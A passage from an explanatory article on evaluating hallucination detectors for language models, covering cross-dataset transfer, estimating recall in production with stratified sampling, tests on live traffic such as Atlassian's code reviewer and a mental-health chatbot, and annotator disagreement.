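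These results are evidence against the claim that detectors of this kind always fall to chance on new data, but they are weaker evidence about real use. *TriLens* includes HaluEval, where the wording of an answer often reveals the label. Testing a text-only baseline on the same 12 transfers would show how much this affects the results. Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets, but it trains and tests each probe on the same dataset, so it doesn't measure transfer between them.

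The fourth guideline relies on the principle that a detector should give opposite verdicts on opposite claims. If it accepts "the Orrin ferry runs in January", it should reject "the Orrin ferry does not run in January". If it gives both the same verdict, one verdict is wrong, so counting such pairs gives a minimum error rate without any labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of opposite claims in tests of 15 open models, and also trains on four datasets and tests on a fifth. It warns that the minimum no longer holds if pairs are badly built, with both claims true or both false. This could easily happen in a deployed product, which would have to generate the opposite claims itself.

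*RAGognizer* (2026) illustrates the fifth guideline by scoring every token of an answer and reporting token-level AUROC on three datasets. Its detector performs well on all three, while LettuceDetect, which reads only text, does well on the type of dataset it trained on and worse on the others. Detectors that mark which words are wrong are easier to test for artifacts, because an annotator can check whether the marked words are wrong.

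### Estimating recall in production

Held-out tests use labelled datasets, but in a running product, staff usually read only the outputs that the detector flags. They can then measure precision but not recall, because they don't know how many errors the detector missed.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) measures recall against 59 hallucinations that experts had confirmed, but all 59 came from questions that the pipeline itself had flagged at least once. The measured recall is therefore too high, because the total leaves out errors that no run flagged. For that reason, the experts also checked a sample of claims that the pipeline had accepted.

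To estimate recall, the developer needs a random sample of both groups:

recall = Fp / (Fp + Um)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, p is the share of checked flagged outputs that contain a hallucination, and m is the same share for checked unflagged outputs.

In an invented example, a detector flags 5,000 of 100,000 outputs. Staff check 500 of the flagged outputs and find hallucinations in 150, so precision is 30% and about 1,500 of the flagged outputs contain hallucinations. They also check 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged outputs and find hallucinations in 20, or 2%, so the detector missed about 1,900. Recall is therefore about 1,500 / 3,400, or 44%.

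The recall estimate is rough because it depends on those 20 errors. The 95% interval for 20 out of 1,000 is 1.3% to 3.1%, which puts recall between 34% and 55%. Adding the uncertainty in precision barely changes this range, so checking more alarms would do little to narrow it.

Checking unflagged outputs is more efficient if staff group them by detector score and sample from each group. Suppose 10,000 of the 95,000 unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold. Staff check 200 of these and find 34 errors (17%), then check 800 of the other 85,000 and find 2 (0.25%).

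| Group | Outputs | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 200 | 34 | 1,700 |
| Lower scores | 85,000 | 800 | 2 | about 210 |

The estimate is still 44%, but the range narrows to about 36% to 51%. A plain random sample would need about twice as many checks to get a range this narrow. Each group has to be weighted by its size. Without that weighting, applying the rate of 36 errors in 1,000 checks to all 95,000 outputs would give 3,420 missed errors and a recall of 30%.

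The gain can be larger when a detector ranks outputs well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), on a system at the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulated a classifier with a recall of 0.95 and compared random sampling with sampling 60 items from each of ten score bands. Over 1,000 repetitions, both methods gave the right recall on average, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014 with score bands and 0.034 with random sampling. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, proves that under mild conditions a related method is unbiased and more precise than either of the two techniques it combines. The method can help even if the scores are noisy, though the gain may be limited if they match the errors very poorly.

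Staff still need to check the lowest scores, because any error that the detector rates as perfectly safe will be among them. In the example, each error that staff find there represents more than 100 others.

Even a low rate of false labels can distort the recall estimate. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of sound outputs as hallucinated, about half of the 20 errors in the first sample aren't real, and the true recall is about 60% rather than the estimated 44%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare content in general. When one item in 1,000 is a real case and the labeller wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the measured cases are false. Overlooked errors don't change the recall estimate if annotators miss the same share among flagged and unflagged outputs. But annotators are more likely to notice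 errors in outputs they know were flagged, so the developer should mix the two groups and hide the detector's verdicts. Rechecking every supposed error among the unflagged outputs takes little work because there are so few.

### Tests on live traffic

In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on comments from Atlassian's AI code reviewer. More than 4,000 engineers use the reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to the company's software. In a typical hallucination, the reviewer warns of a database attack in a change that doesn't touch a database. HalluJudge prompts a general model, Gemini 3 or GPT-5.1, to rate how well each comment fits the change.

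In the first test, researchers labelled 143 comments, of which 32 were hallucinated. The best version had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.85 each. Recall on the hallucinated comments alone can't be 0.85, because catching 27 of the 32 gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The figures are probably averages of the scores for hallucinated and sound comments. If those averages are weighted by group size, recall is the same as accuracy, and a judge that never flagged a comment would have a recall of 0.78.

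The second test used 2,000 comments from three months of production. Engineers had rated 557 of them, giving 370 (66%) a thumbs up and the rest a thumbs down. Among the rated comments that HalluJudge passed, 67% to 72% had a thumbs up, depending on the version. The researchers call this well aligned with developers' preferences, but it is only 1 to 6 percentage points above the rate for all rated comments. The published figures imply that, for the version that did best in the first test, about 65% of the flagged comments had a thumbs up, almost the same as for the comments it passed. For the version with the largest gap, the rates were 72% for passed comments and 61% for flagged ones.

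This doesn't prove that HalluJudge fails, because engineers' reactions are poor labels for hallucination. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may react out of politeness or personal taste, and that a comment can be accurate but useless. Labelling a random sample of the 2,000 comments, both passed and flagged, would have tested HalluJudge directly.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) has a better design, although it studies a different kind of detector. Its classifier flags signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. To find what the classifier missed, the researchers had a language model judge 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 four times each. The model flagged 576 at least once. The classifier had already caught 300 of these, and clinicians read the other 276. Over a total of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed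 80 that the classifier had missed.

The language model could miss the same cases as the classifier, so clinicians also did a blinded review of 600 random conversations. They found relevant content in six, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. Zero failures of the whole system in 600 conversations is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.5%, or 100 in 20,000. Six cases are far too few to estimate the classifier's recall. The same combination would suit tests of hallucination detectors, with a second detector to find likely misses and a random sample to find what both detectors miss.

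Other projects monitor a product without measuring how well the monitor works. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes round-the-clock inspection of a food delivery company's customer service conversations, and reports that the share of bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five updates of the agent. Those figures describe the agent's performance, and would omit any failure that the inspection can't recognise.

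*MAM-AI* (2026), a project to build a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used Lynx, a ready-made detector with 70 billion parameters, to check the assistant's answers. Lynx's precision was only 0.36 to 0.57, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then sorted each alarm by a fixed rubric, and only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This removes false alarms but can't recover errors that Lynx missed, so the final hallucination rate leaves out those missed errors.

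### Annotators, private logs and old test sets

All of these tests depend on labels, and people disagree about what the labels should be. Chen and colleagues trained their 18 annotators in two rounds, after which a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. They therefore assigned two annotators to each sentence and added more, two at a time up to six, when there was no clear majority. Later they dropped the weakest annotators, using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of disagreements.

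Labelling test data with a language model instead of people can badly distort the results. When Chen and colleagues scored detectors against labels from a language model, a language-model judge prompted with a few examples had an F1 of 0.93 and the fine-tuned detector 0.71. Against human labels, they scored 0.69 and 0.66. The judge's large lead came mostly from matching the other model's labels, including the wrong ones. Labels should therefore come from people or from a source that works differently from the detectors under test.

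Disagreement among annotators also limits the score that a detector can reach. Ren and colleagues compared pairs of annotators on real chats, treating one person's labels as the truth, and the average F1 was 0.74. The best detector's F1 on those chats was 0.64, much closer to the annotators' average than to a perfect 1. Implicit errors can be hard for both detectors and annotators. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that an automatic detector caught 98.9% of overt errors but 54.3% of implicit ones, and that annotators agreed on the implicit ones with a kappa of only 0.45. Publishing each annotator's labels, with separate results for the outputs on which all of them agreed, shows how much of a low score comes from disputed cases.

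Outsiders can't repeat Atlassian's test because the company kept its data private. Public chat logs, like those used by Ren and colleagues, are a partial substitute, but people who try out models on a public website may ask different questions than a company's customers do. Companies can also run an outside detector on their own logs and publish only the annotation guide, the sampling plan and the counts for each group. Anyone could then recalculate precision and recall without seeing the conversations.

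Published test sets also become outdated. Ren and colleagues' chats date from 2023, and even TRIVIA+, published in 2026, uses answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model from 2024. The prompts and source documents stay useful for longer than the answers. Developers can give them to a current generator, label a sample of the new answers and keep the old answers as a fixed reference. If the detector's score falls only on the new answers, the generator's outputs have changed, whereas a fall on both sets means the detector itself has changed.

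Labels need the same care when rules or facts change. Jiang and colleagues judge each conversation by the company policy in force at the time. When the policy changes, they build a new simulation test from the latest version and then freeze that test. A test of the Orrin ferry's assistant would likewise need a date on every note, so that "40 passengers" is labeled correct for the year when it was true.
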